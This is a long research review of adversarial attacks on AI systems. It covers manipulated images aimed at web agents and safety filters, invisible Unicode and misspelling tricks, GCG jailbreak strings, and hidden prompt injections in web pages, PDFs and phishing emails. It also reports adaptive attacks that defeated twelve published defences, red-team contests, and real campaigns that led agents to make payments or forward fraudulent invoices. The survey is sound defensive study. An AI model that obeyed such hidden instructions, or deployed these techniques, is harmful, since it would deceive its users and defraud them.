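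Once SeeAct had clicked on the attacker's listing, it usually completed the deal. Of whole tasks, 86.9% ended in the purchase, booking or choice that the attacker wanted. Liu and colleagues' optimised picture achieved its goal far less often, but making a model write out a complete command is much harder than swaying its choice between similar listings, which is all WebMirage has to do.

EIA's low success rate is poor evidence about human-plausible text, because a shopper would find its alert strange. The alert tells the agent to abandon its task and click on the listing. Zhang and colleagues' routine-looking pop-ups succeeded far more often, though on a different agent and with a different goal. Neither study tested both plausible pop-ups and altered pictures on the same agent.

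A pop-up is the easier choice for an attacker who can display one. A fixed pop-up needs no access to the model and can lead to malware or a stolen password. A seller who controls only her own listing can't show a pop-up, so an altered picture is more useful to her, provided she knows which open model the agent uses. She could also write a more persuasive product description, but neither study tested that.

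### Making a safety filter reject harmless pictures

Some attacks depend on the altered picture looking normal to people. Many AI services use a separate guard model to check users' pictures and text before the main model receives them. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) showed how to make a guard model reject harmless pictures. The attacker alters photographs of everyday scenes and posts them online. When other people download them and use them in ordinary requests, such as asking an AI service to edit a photograph, the guard model blocks those requests.

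The attacker might be a competitor who wants the service to seem unreliable. The photographs must look untouched, because she relies on innocent people to keep sharing them. A picture that showed violence would also fail, because the filter would be right to reject it.

She doesn't know what text people will send with the picture. Shi and colleagues therefore make the picture itself look dangerous to the filter. They collect $N$ pictures that really are unsafe and adjust the harmless one until the filter's image encoder gives it similar numbers. Let $z$ be the numbers for the altered picture and $z_j$ those for the $j$-th unsafe one. The attack tries to increase

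$$\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(\frac{\cos(z, z_j)}{\tau}\right)\right),$$

where $\cos$ measures similarity and a smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to the unsafe pictures that are already closest. A second term checks that the filter's verdict actually changes on a set of sample requests. Using many unsafe pictures matters, since the success rate was 38% with one and 85% with 100.

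Shi and colleagues tested four open guard models with white-box access and realistic requests that the optimisation had not used. With an $\epsilon$ of 8/255, the models rejected between 70% and 81% of the altered pictures, and with 16/255 between 76% and 86%. They rejected almost none of the originals. The attacker could also choose which violation a model reported, and one model labelled 80.6% of the altered pictures as violent crime.

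Ordinary image processing helped only a little. At 8/255, JPEG compression reduced the success rate on one guard model from 78.4% to 71.2%, and simple smoothing, the most effective of the three methods, reduced it to 61.4%. However, pictures made for one guard model fooled the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues argue that this suits an attacker who is a competitor, because the competitor's own guard model keeps working. But the attacker has to know which guard model the target uses, so a service with a private one is much harder to attack this way.

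### Do natural-looking attacks look natural?

Researchers often describe their attacks as natural without testing whether people agree. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed 48 attacks that use physical objects, such as painted cars and printed patches. Twenty of the papers describing these attacks emphasised that their attack looked natural or inconspicuous. Eleven of those reported no experiment to support the claim, and only five had tested it on people.

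Li and colleagues then recreated five attacks on vehicles in a driving simulator and had 126 people rate the pictures for naturalness from 1 to 5. Unmodified cars scored 3.93 on average, and cars with harmless painted designs scored 2.85. The most natural-looking attack scored 2.77, close to the harmless designs, so a passer-by might find such a car unusual without suspecting an attack. The other four attacks scored between 2.13 and 2.48.

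*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of attacks that don't limit how far pixels may change. Three of the attacks recolour a picture, and three use diffusion models, a type of image generator. Each of 346 online participants saw 50 real and 50 altered photographs and rated each from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

| Attack | Main change | Fooled the model | Altered pictures | Real pictures |
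|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Sharpens edges, distorts backgrounds | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| SemanticAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| ACA | Redraws the picture | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| DiffAttack | Alters edges in the background | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| cAdv | Recolours some regions | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours segments with colours from real scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

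Fazlija and colleagues set 0.2 points as the largest difference they would treat as practically zero. The smallest gap was 1.1 points, so people could tell the altered pictures from real ones under all six attacks. The participants knew that some pictures were altered and had practised on examples, so a casual viewer would probably notice less. The target model had also been trained to resist small pixel changes, which may have forced the attacks to make larger ones.

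Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the model does not go together with looking natural. Their figures suggest a stronger conclusion, that an attacker may well have to give up some success for a more convincing picture. The two most natural-looking attacks fooled the model least often, and the least natural-looking one fooled it most often, though six attacks are too few to establish a rule. A researcher who relied on automated measures of image quality would have missed this pattern, because those measures ranked Natural Color Fool as the best of the six.

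Some attacks do pass a human test. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, designed a patch meant to be invisible. Their method picks a spot that influences the model's output and has enough texture to hide changes, then alters the brightness of its pixels but not their basic colour. They showed 28 people pairs of original and altered pictures. The participants identified only 4.2% of these patches, compared with 94.5% of conventional patches with pixel changes limited to 16/255. All 28 had a background in machine learning, so they probably knew better than most what to look for.

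The 94.5% figure also casts doubt on Shi and colleagues' claim that their pictures are visually indistinguishable from the originals, since their larger changes had the same limit of 16/255. They checked this claim with examples and an automated measure, not with human raters. A change confined to a square is probably easier to spot than one spread over a whole photograph, so the figure may not apply directly. But someone who downloads a street photograph has no original to compare it with, so pictures used in the false-alarm attack need to be plausible more than imperceptible, in the terms that Travers and colleagues use for audio.

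### Patches, road signs and cameras

A digital picture that fools a model may fail when printed, because the printer, the light and the camera all change the pixels. Dutta and Zhang's digital patches made a common image classifier choose the attacker's label 99.5% of the time. Their printed patches, which they had not specially prepared for the physical world, succeeded 70% of the time on average. The study's 28 participants judged digital pictures, so it doesn't show that a printed patch is also hard to see.

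The digital patches covered 14% of each picture, and Dutta and Zhang note that smaller ones work less well. A sticker on a distant road sign covers far less of a car camera's view, so its pattern takes up only a few pixels. Li and colleagues found that attacks on vehicles look more natural from further away and in brighter light, and that the right conditions could raise naturalness ratings by up to 35%. Distance may therefore make an attack harder for people to notice while weakening its effect on the model.

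As with sound played through the air, an attacker can optimise a pattern to work under many simulated conditions, but this usually makes it more conspicuous. Software can also find conspicuous patches. Dutta and Zhang tested patches against six defences, and one older, highly visible patch succeeded between 0% and 47% of the time, compared with between 79% and 100% for their own patch.

Road signs are also difficult targets because a car's camera takes many pictures as it approaches a sign, and fooling the model in one of them may not be enough if the software combines its readings. An adversarial sticker also has to stay in place where drivers and road workers can see and remove it. An attacker who just wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down without knowing anything about the model.

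A fixed camera, such as one at a building's entrance, gives an attacker better conditions. She can choose where to stand and when to arrive, and she may be able to try again if she fails. If a guard is watching, she also needs a disguise or printed object that looks ordinary. Ratings collected by Li, Fazlija and their colleagues suggest that this is harder to achieve than many attack papers claim.

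## Which kind of attack works better on systems that read text?

Readable sentences have usually worked better than computed strings of characters against chatbots and AI agents, and an attacker can write such sentences without access to the model's parameters. Many of them would still look odd to anyone who found them in an email, because they imitate system messages or the model's own reasoning.

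Attackers can also alter words so that a classifier misjudges them, add an optimised string of nonsense, or hide an instruction from view.

### Misspellings and odd synonyms

Much of the early research studied attacks on text classifiers, such as spam filters and programs that sort reviews into positive and negative. The attacker starts with a text that the classifier labels correctly, then changes letters or words until the label changes. Tonni and colleagues give two altered versions of a film review that begins "graced with". One attack misspells the first word as "gaced", which a reader could take for a typing error. The other swaps in rough synonyms, so that "american teen comedies" becomes "usa childish comedies".

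Readers can see every word in both versions, so whether each one is human-plausible depends on whether they accept the wording. They may well accept the typing error, but probably not the clumsy synonyms.

Morris and colleagues tested this on sentences from film reviews. A program called TextFooler had replaced words with synonyms in half of the sentences, and ten judges decided whether each sentence was genuine or computer-altered. According to Tonni and colleagues, the judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges knew some sentences were altered, so an unsuspecting reader would probably catch fewer.

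The effect varied widely between sentences, which the average does not show. Seven of the ten judges flagged a sentence calling a film "restrained by its predictable conspiring", while only one flagged the original, "hampered by its predictable plot". In another pair, five judges flagged the original and the same number flagged the altered sentence.

Tonni and colleagues based their graded ratings on sentences altered by four common attacks and trained a model to predict the ratings. They then used its predictions to steer an attack towards wording that people find less suspicious, which a real attacker could also do.

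Readers' suspicion matters when a text has to persuade a person as well as fool a machine. A phishing email must get past the spam filter and then convince the recipient, and security courses teach people to look for errors, so the misspellings that fool the filter may give the email away. A fake review is also useless if readers dismiss it. But someone who posts abuse only needs the victim to understand it, so odd spelling barely weakens the attack. Suspicion doesn't matter at all when an AI agent reads a page that no person will open.

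### Characters nobody can see

An attacker can avoid this trade-off by making changes that don't appear on the screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some invisible characters. Many have legitimate uses, such as keeping letters apart in scripts that normally join them. If a spammer puts one in the middle of "prize", the word looks the same, but the filter receives a different sequence of characters and may not recognise it.

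Many characters could serve this purpose. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file. It kept 130 as invisible, though some may show up in other programs. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) describes related tricks, including backspace characters that remove text from the display and characters that change the reading order.

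Look-alike letters have a similar effect. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) found that replacing letters with visually similar ones substantially lowered models' performance on several tasks but affected people only mildly or not at all.

These changes also work outside the laboratory. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested phone apps, online services and open models that detect spam. They texted the apps from a newly registered SIM card so that the sender's history couldn't affect the result. Every system missed more than 5% of ordinary spam, and every system was vulnerable to altered messages. They also checked that their invisible changes survived delivery to a real phone. Invisible changes therefore have a clear advantage over misspellings for an attacker who has to fool both a spam filter and a person, at least until the filter's developer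 removes the characters they rely on before classification.

### Strings of nonsense

To attack a language model, an attacker can add a string of tokens that makes a forbidden answer more likely. Suppose she wants a 20-token string $s$. She looks for the one that maximises

$$\log p(\text{compliant opening} \mid \text{request}, s),$$

because a model that starts to comply will often continue. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings, so she can't try them all.

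The best-known search program, GCG, uses gradients to predict which replacement tokens would help most at each position in the string. It tests some of these replacements on the model, keeps the best and repeats the process.

The prediction is much less reliable for text than for a picture, because the attacker can only swap whole tokens, and the available tokens may be far from the change the gradient indicates. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG uses 500 rounds with 512 queries each. That makes 256,000 queries for one 20-token string.

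*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes the strings as unreadable and unlike anything a user would send, which makes them easier for a filter to recognise.

### The page on the screen and the text in the model

A browser follows a web page's styling rules, which set colours and sizes and may hide some passages. Software that extracts the page's text for a language model often ignores these rules, so the model receives hidden passages and white text on a white background in the same form as visible text.

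Saxton (2026) tested this in *Hidden prompts in web content* with a fake council page about bin collections. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden and one in plain view. The extraction software dropped two of the hidden ones, which were in a code comment and an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary page text. The visible page priced a subscription at £52, but one instruction was to say that it was free.

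Saxton asked his own AI system about the bins in three ways. Each time, it gave the correct price, identified the four instructions as untrusted and followed none of them. This was one page and one person's system, but it shows why researchers need to measure whether instructions reach a system separately from whether the system follows them.

An attacker can also encode a whole instruction in invisible characters. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) used two such codes, one that represents each letter as eight invisible characters standing for ones and zeros, and another that gives each letter its own invisible counterpart. Graves hid instructions to give a wrong answer in 30 trivia questions and tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded.

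The models followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time when they had no programming tool and no hint about the code. With a tool but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both, it reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and code, since a model given the hint can write a short program to decode the message. An attacker who controls only a web page usually can't add hints to the developer's instructions, so the rates without hints better reflect that threat.

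### A sixth problem

A PDF can hold machine-readable text that differs from what appears on the page. In Howard's November 2026 experiment, the hidden text in the algebra quiz included the invisible sixth problem, a request for the assistant's identity, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction to write a phrase from *The Shining*. Howard gave Claude and Codex this file and an unmodified version.

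The assistants had been asked only for a complete answer sheet. Both ignored the request for a signature, left out the film phrase, and did not visibly identify themselves in response to the hidden request. But both solved the extra sixth problem, although Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions. Claude explained that it had included the problem for completeness. With the unmodified quiz, neither assistant added a problem.

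The hidden text that looked like ordinary schoolwork worked, while the commands addressed to an AI failed. But the experiment ran each assistant only once on each file, so it can't give a failure rate. Solving an extra equation is also harmless, and arguably reasonable for an assistant told to be complete.

This suggests that hiding a text keeps the reader from seeing it but doesn't ensure that the model will act on it. The model may be more likely to follow a routine-looking request than a strange command, so an attacker can hide a request that would look ordinary if anyone saw it.

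### Twelve defences, four kinds of search

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released tests of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested against fixed lists of known attacks, or against search programs that weren't adapted to the defence.

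Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers instead. Each attacker repeats a cycle of proposing texts, scoring the results and using the best ones to produce more. The researchers ran this cycle in four ways:

- **Gradient search** used GCG, which needs white-box access.
- **Reinforcement learning** had a language model write an attack, read the defended model's reply and try again for five rounds. Training then adjusted the attacking model to favour what had worked.
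- **Evolutionary search** kept a pool of promising texts. One language model rewrote them, and another scored the new versions.
- **Human red-teaming**, in which people play the attacker to find weaknesses, took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers tested each defence only with the methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

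| Type of defence | Defences | Result of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% success on each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% success |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more on the first three, 71% on PIGuard |
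| Secret test of the input | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed Data Sentinel in every case; 95% success on MELON |

The attack on MELON succeeded 95% of the time when the attacker knew how the defence worked, and 76% of the time without that knowledge. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker's goal was to make the model perform a different task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy.

The highest success rates also depend on the model behind the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, evolutionary search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time across the seven defences tested with that model, and 75% of the time with no defence. These rates are well below the headline figure, but a fixed attack from AgentDojo, the public test environment used for these trials, never worked on GPT-5 Mini.

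Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, such as notifying someone before opening a list of participants. These were hard for detectors to catch because nothing in them was obviously harmful. Some might pass as a colleague's note, but others imitated system notices or addressed automated systems directly, which an employee would probably find odd. Nasr and colleagues didn't ask people to judge the texts.

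### People and gradients

On images, simple gradient attacks break defences far more effectively than people can. Nasr and colleagues argue that people are the more effective attackers against language models. Small changes in wording can alter a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways, so gradients are a poor guide. Existing automated attacks are also slow and need careful tuning. People can use the context, notice how a defence responds and change their whole approach.

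A direct comparison of human attackers and evolutionary search covers 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The human participants as a group succeeded in all 29, while the search program succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries for each. These results exaggerate a single person's advantage over the program, because hundreds of people could try each combination and the program had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

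The comparison also doesn't test gradient search, since evolutionary search doesn't use gradients. Nasr and colleagues tried gradient search on only one defence, RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the model's prompt. Gradient search succeeded 96% of the time, almost as often as reinforcement learning (98%), which they recommend over it.

Other white-box attacks have also done well. Bayoumi and colleagues cite an attack by Pandya and colleagues that used a model's internal attention to guide its search. It reached success rates of up to 85% to 95% against StruQ and a related defence. *AutoPI* (2026) cites white-box attacks that succeeded more than 50% of the time against each of the eight agent defences tested. Computed attacks on text can clearly work, but they need access to the model's parameters and a lot of computation, and their search is unreliable.

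Using a second language model to write the attack avoids most of these problems. Bayoumi and colleagues ran a small open model as the attacker on one consumer graphics card and gave it ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. The attacker succeeded 74.3% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B without a defence, compared with 34.0% for a fixed set of prompts. With the researchers' strongest defence, the rates fell to 45.0% and 9.7%.

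Most of the gain came from the extra attempts. In one trial, an attacker that was told only that its earlier attempts had failed, without seeing the replies, still succeeded on 70 of 100 requests against the undefended model. The attacks read like ordinary conversation, although a jailbreak involves no unsuspecting person who must be deceived.

### Competitions in 2026

The security company Gray Swan ran a public prompt injection contest with AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a code file, and tried to make an agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's reply also had to hide this from the user.

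Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Despite these low rates, at least one attack worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main contest, and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

The participants had an easier task than most real attackers, because they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they could also write text that no reader would believe, because the rules required the agent's reply, but not the planted text, to look innocent.

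The leading strategies used that freedom. The most successful one, which worked 4.3% of the time, inserted fake reasoning that the agent might mistake for its own. Another group of 63 nearly identical texts claimed that the agent was in a simulation and supplied an imaginary control panel. These texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A person could read them but would be unlikely to accept them as part of an ordinary email, so they were overt attacks rather than human-plausible ones.

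Readable attacks also transferred between models much better than the image jailbreaks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. The 44 attacks in the transfer test that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. An attacker who finds a text that works on a well-defended model can therefore expect it to work on many others.

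Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a new version in October with $300,000 in prizes.

### Can a language model write the attack?

Expert red-teamers are expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven of them spent 144 hours and submitted 2,894 strategies, at a total cost of about $20,000. The 386 strategies that worked on at least one model therefore cost about $52 each.

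*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to do this work. During training, it attacked a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their tasks.

The researchers then reused scenarios from Gray Swan's contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did best, succeeding in 84% of scenarios compared with 13% for people, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026).

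The contest was unequal because the human participants spread their efforts over 13 models whose names they didn't know, while GPT-Red could concentrate on one target. GPT-5.1 was also included only in the last part. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. Even so, GPT-5.5's result suggests that an attacker no longer needs much skill to match a typical contestant.

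An automated attacker can succeed many times using only a few ideas. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection may contain one attack repeated many times. In early experiments, Wallace and colleagues similarly found that an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. They reduced the problem by training the attacker against many defenders at once.

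It is less clear whether language models write *plausible* attacks as well as people do, because these tests measured success against agents and didn't ask people to judge the texts. One of GPT-Red's most effective methods was fake reasoning, which human contestants also used. A person would probably notice an assistant's supposed thoughts in the middle of a search result. According to OpenAI, such attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

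During GPT-Red's jailbreak training, a filter rejected attacks that didn't resemble plausible user conversations. GPT-Red also learned to make pictures, including what Wallace and colleagues consider a highly realistic coffee-shop receipt with a fake web address. A language model can easily write a natural business email, but an email that has to satisfy a careful reader can't use fake reasoning or an imaginary control panel. None of these experiments measured how much less successful attacks would be without those techniques.

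## What do real attackers use?

Real attackers have mostly used simple methods that need no access to a model's parameters. They write believable invoices, hide sentences in web pages and emails, and insert invisible characters into words that spam filters look for. Security companies documented all three methods in 2026, sometimes in millions of messages. Their reports are much better evidence of what attackers try than of what works, and the reports on AI assistants and agents contain no confirmed losses.

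### Three cases from industry

At a research seminar in July 2022, some attendees from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) discussed this remark in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by academics and staff of companies including Meta and Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then studied two working systems and a contest.

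A cybersecurity company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that have been around for decades. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* by Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), which reuses pages from this case, mentions blurry logos and added background patterns. It also describes the 9,000 pages as ones the detector missed, but the detector was only reported to be uncertain about them, so the number is not a count of successful evasions.

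Facebook's spam detector shows why a gradient may be of little use to a spammer. Each of its four layers combines machine learning with other methods. The early layers block high-volume attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Deep learning helps most in the last layer, which few events reach. The decision is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may never find out what stopped a post, or whether a model evaluated it.

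CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which the company supplied a detector that reads a page's HTML, and contestants had to get phishing pages past it without changing how the pages looked in a browser. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit a solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries therefore misses part of the effort an attack takes, because saving queries can take a lot of working time.

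The contestants made machine-only inputs by hand. They altered the pages' code in ways a visitor would not have seen, so the contest also doesn't fit a simple contrast between computed, invisible attacks and handmade, visible ones.

The three cases are good evidence that attackers can achieve a lot without gradients, but weaker evidence that nobody uses them, since they cover one company's detector, one platform and one contest. The researchers acknowledge this, writing of gradient use by real attackers that "we cannot prove it (yet)". Later papers add little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection, but it cites earlier work led by Apruzzese rather than reporting a new search.

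### Why attackers might not bother

Apruzzese and colleagues stress that an attacker will generally choose the method that achieves her goal with the least money and effort. They quote a comment that the expensive part of such an attack is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not optimising an adversarial example. Academic researchers have given such costs little attention. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

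Attackers can also replace some of the computation with guessing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used a gradient-guided search against a working malware detector, but notes that a real attacker might instead try random changes and keep whichever worked best, much like the guess-and-check method for images.

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector, which limits how far its maker can alter it. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people screenshots of real and fake websites. For half of the people, the fakes were ordinary phishing pages. For the other half, they were phishing pages that had evaded a detector, including some made by real criminals that had evaded a commercial detector. People spotted the criminals' evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing. The researchers had altered other pages themselves in four ways. Pages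 with added typing errors were also easier to spot, but the other three kinds of change fooled people about as often as unaltered phishing.

The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual. The ordinary phishing pages came from an older collection and were made by other criminals, so the evasive pages may have looked worse because their makers were careless, not because evasion requires ugly pages.

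### What companies expose

Whether an attack is practical also depends on what outsiders can access. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks on AI. These include evasion, which is the use of adversarial inputs, as well as tampering with training data, copying a model and extracting private information from it.

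All six were possible against some of the systems in the survey. But researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than they do in practice. Companies tended to let outsiders send inputs and see outputs, or to give them no access. Black-box evasion research also assumed impractically many queries. Companies' data often had fewer features (separate input values) than research data, which probably makes imperceptible perturbations less effective, because they work by changing many values together.

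The survey measures opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks. It also provides little evidence about assistants like the one in the salary-spreadsheet example. Grosse and colleagues recruited through social media, personal contacts and online AI communities, and they excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A company that wouldn't let outsiders query its fraud model may still connect an assistant to an inbox that accepts mail from anyone.

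### Text aimed at filters

Much of the hidden text that criminals send targets security software. Scholten and Filar (June 2026), of the email security company Sublime Security, write in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injections they had been seeing tried to get an AI security tool to call a malicious email harmless. They describe one phishing email that opened with an ordinary request to review a shared document. After a long blank space, it had small grey text that imitated browser data and an AI's own reasoning. The same kind of fake reasoning worked well in Gray Swan's contest, but Sublime's software flagged the email.

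Other senders give the model direct instructions. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 that contained hidden instructions for language models to classify it as benign. Some senders give no instructions and instead paste in the text of a genuine newsletter, hoping that its harmless content will outweigh the rest. Whether this works depends on how strong the other warning signs are, according to Sublime Security. A researcher interviewed by IT Brew had seen a few dozen cases of text in a tiny font in a single week, but said, "We did not see it work".

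This padding is common. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in 'text salting' phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda identified more than a million phishing attacks with large amounts of harmless text hidden from the recipient. That figure does not measure how many assistants received hidden instructions, since the padding is not an instruction. Spammers used such methods against filters long before language models.

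The closest documented criminal use of an imperceptible perturbation also came by email. Microsoft (2026) had written a rule to find prompt injections spelled out in invisible Unicode characters. The rule flagged about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Nearly all the new messages offered business loans and credit, and the ones Microsoft sampled contained no hidden instruction. The senders had instead put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" to get past filters. They did this for about three months, mostly on weekdays, and sent up to 2.37 million such messages in a day.

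Microsoft thinks the attackers altered the word mainly to confuse machine-learning classifiers, which would split it into unfamiliar tokens. This real attack used an imperceptible change, but nobody had to compute it.

The invisible character may not have helped the senders much. Microsoft's other checks, such as those on links and the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on it. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that the senders used, tested the technique and said that its moderation system gave the same verdict with and without the character. Both companies have an interest in saying that their defenses worked. Microsoft's other checks could still have missed almost 24,000 of the 2.37 million messages, and Microsoft doesn't report how many emails reached an inbox or how many people fell for them. But the wider campaign began before the senders adopted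 the character and continued after they dropped it, so they evidently didn't depend on it.

### Instructions aimed at assistants and agents

Between July and October 2026, security companies also reported live attempts to influence the assistants and agents people use for work. The table separates what the companies observed from what they confirmed.

| Attempt | What a person sees | What only the machine reads | Confirmed result |
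|---|---|---|---|
| Fake software documentation (July) | A guide and a demand for payment | Instructions to buy a $3 licence | 4 of 26 models paid in a sandbox; no payment by a real user's agent confirmed |
| Fake cryptocurrency site (July) | A copy of a known service | Instructions to treat the site as genuine and rank it first | One model misled in each of two test set-ups |
| Phishing email (October) | A message with a locked attachment | Text that could make an assistant call the email urgent | None reported |
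| Invoice fraud (October 22) | An $88,000 invoice, apparently backed by an executive | An instruction to forward the invoice | None reported; mixed behaviour in tests |

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers both websites. The makers of the fake documentation had manipulated search results so that an agent looking for a certain programming library might land on their page. The page presented the licence as a routine fix for an error message. Its makers hid the instruction from visitors by putting it in off-screen text and in a data field meant for search engines.

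Zscaler then built its own agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 language models. Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the payment. No real money was at risk. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received real payments, but these were larger than the amount this page requested, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier scams.

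The hidden instruction may not have caused the four payments. The page also showed the payment demand openly, with a choice of card or cryptocurrency, because its makers wanted to cheat human developers too. Zscaler doesn't report testing the same page without the hidden text, so an agent might have paid for the same reason a person would, because the licence looked like a normal requirement.

The other website imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site as genuine when given the page and other web sources but not the official site. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when given only the fake page. None of the 26 models accepted it when Zscaler also supplied the official site. In this test, the context a model received mattered more than how persuasive the hidden text was.

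Barracuda's *How attackers poison AI tools and defenses* (2025) had already described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. According to Mascellino, the message the company analysed in October 2026 seemed to be internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain and had the same sender and recipient address. If the employee overlooked the email, the hidden text could get her assistant to recommend it. The assistant would then help deceive its own user, but the theft would still depend on her opening the attachment. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Its other examples include a CV with a hidden instruction for a screening tool to give the applicant ten out of ten.

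The invoice fraud went further, because its hidden text contained an instruction for an assistant to forward the email and its attached invoice to what looked like the company's own accounts-payable address (Trent, 2026, *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*). The instruction appeared both in white, one-pixel text and in invisible characters. Sublime Security saw the emails on October 22. They went mainly to financial controllers, appeared to come from a co-founder or chief executive, and included an invented email thread and a 10% discount that would soon expire.

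Forwarding an invoice to accounts payable is the sort of task people give an email assistant. If the assistant complied, the invoice would reach the payments team from a colleague's mailbox, which might make it more credible. Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting it. Trent doesn't mention any model forwarding the email or any company paying the invoice.

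### Invisible, but cheap

Hidden instructions and altered pixels are both machine-only inputs, but hidden instructions are about as easy to produce as a lie. Website owners used white text on white pages to mislead search engines 25 years ago, as Walsh (2026) recalls in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*. An attacker doesn't need a copy of the model or a graphics card, and can send the same text to thousands of companies.

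The hidden wording can also be ordinary. The attackers in these cases relied on concealment, but also on the fact that buying a licence and forwarding an invoice are normal business tasks. Whether people can perceive an attack is therefore a poor guide to the resources or skill it requires. In these respects, white text is more like the fake auditors' letter than like a computed perturbation.

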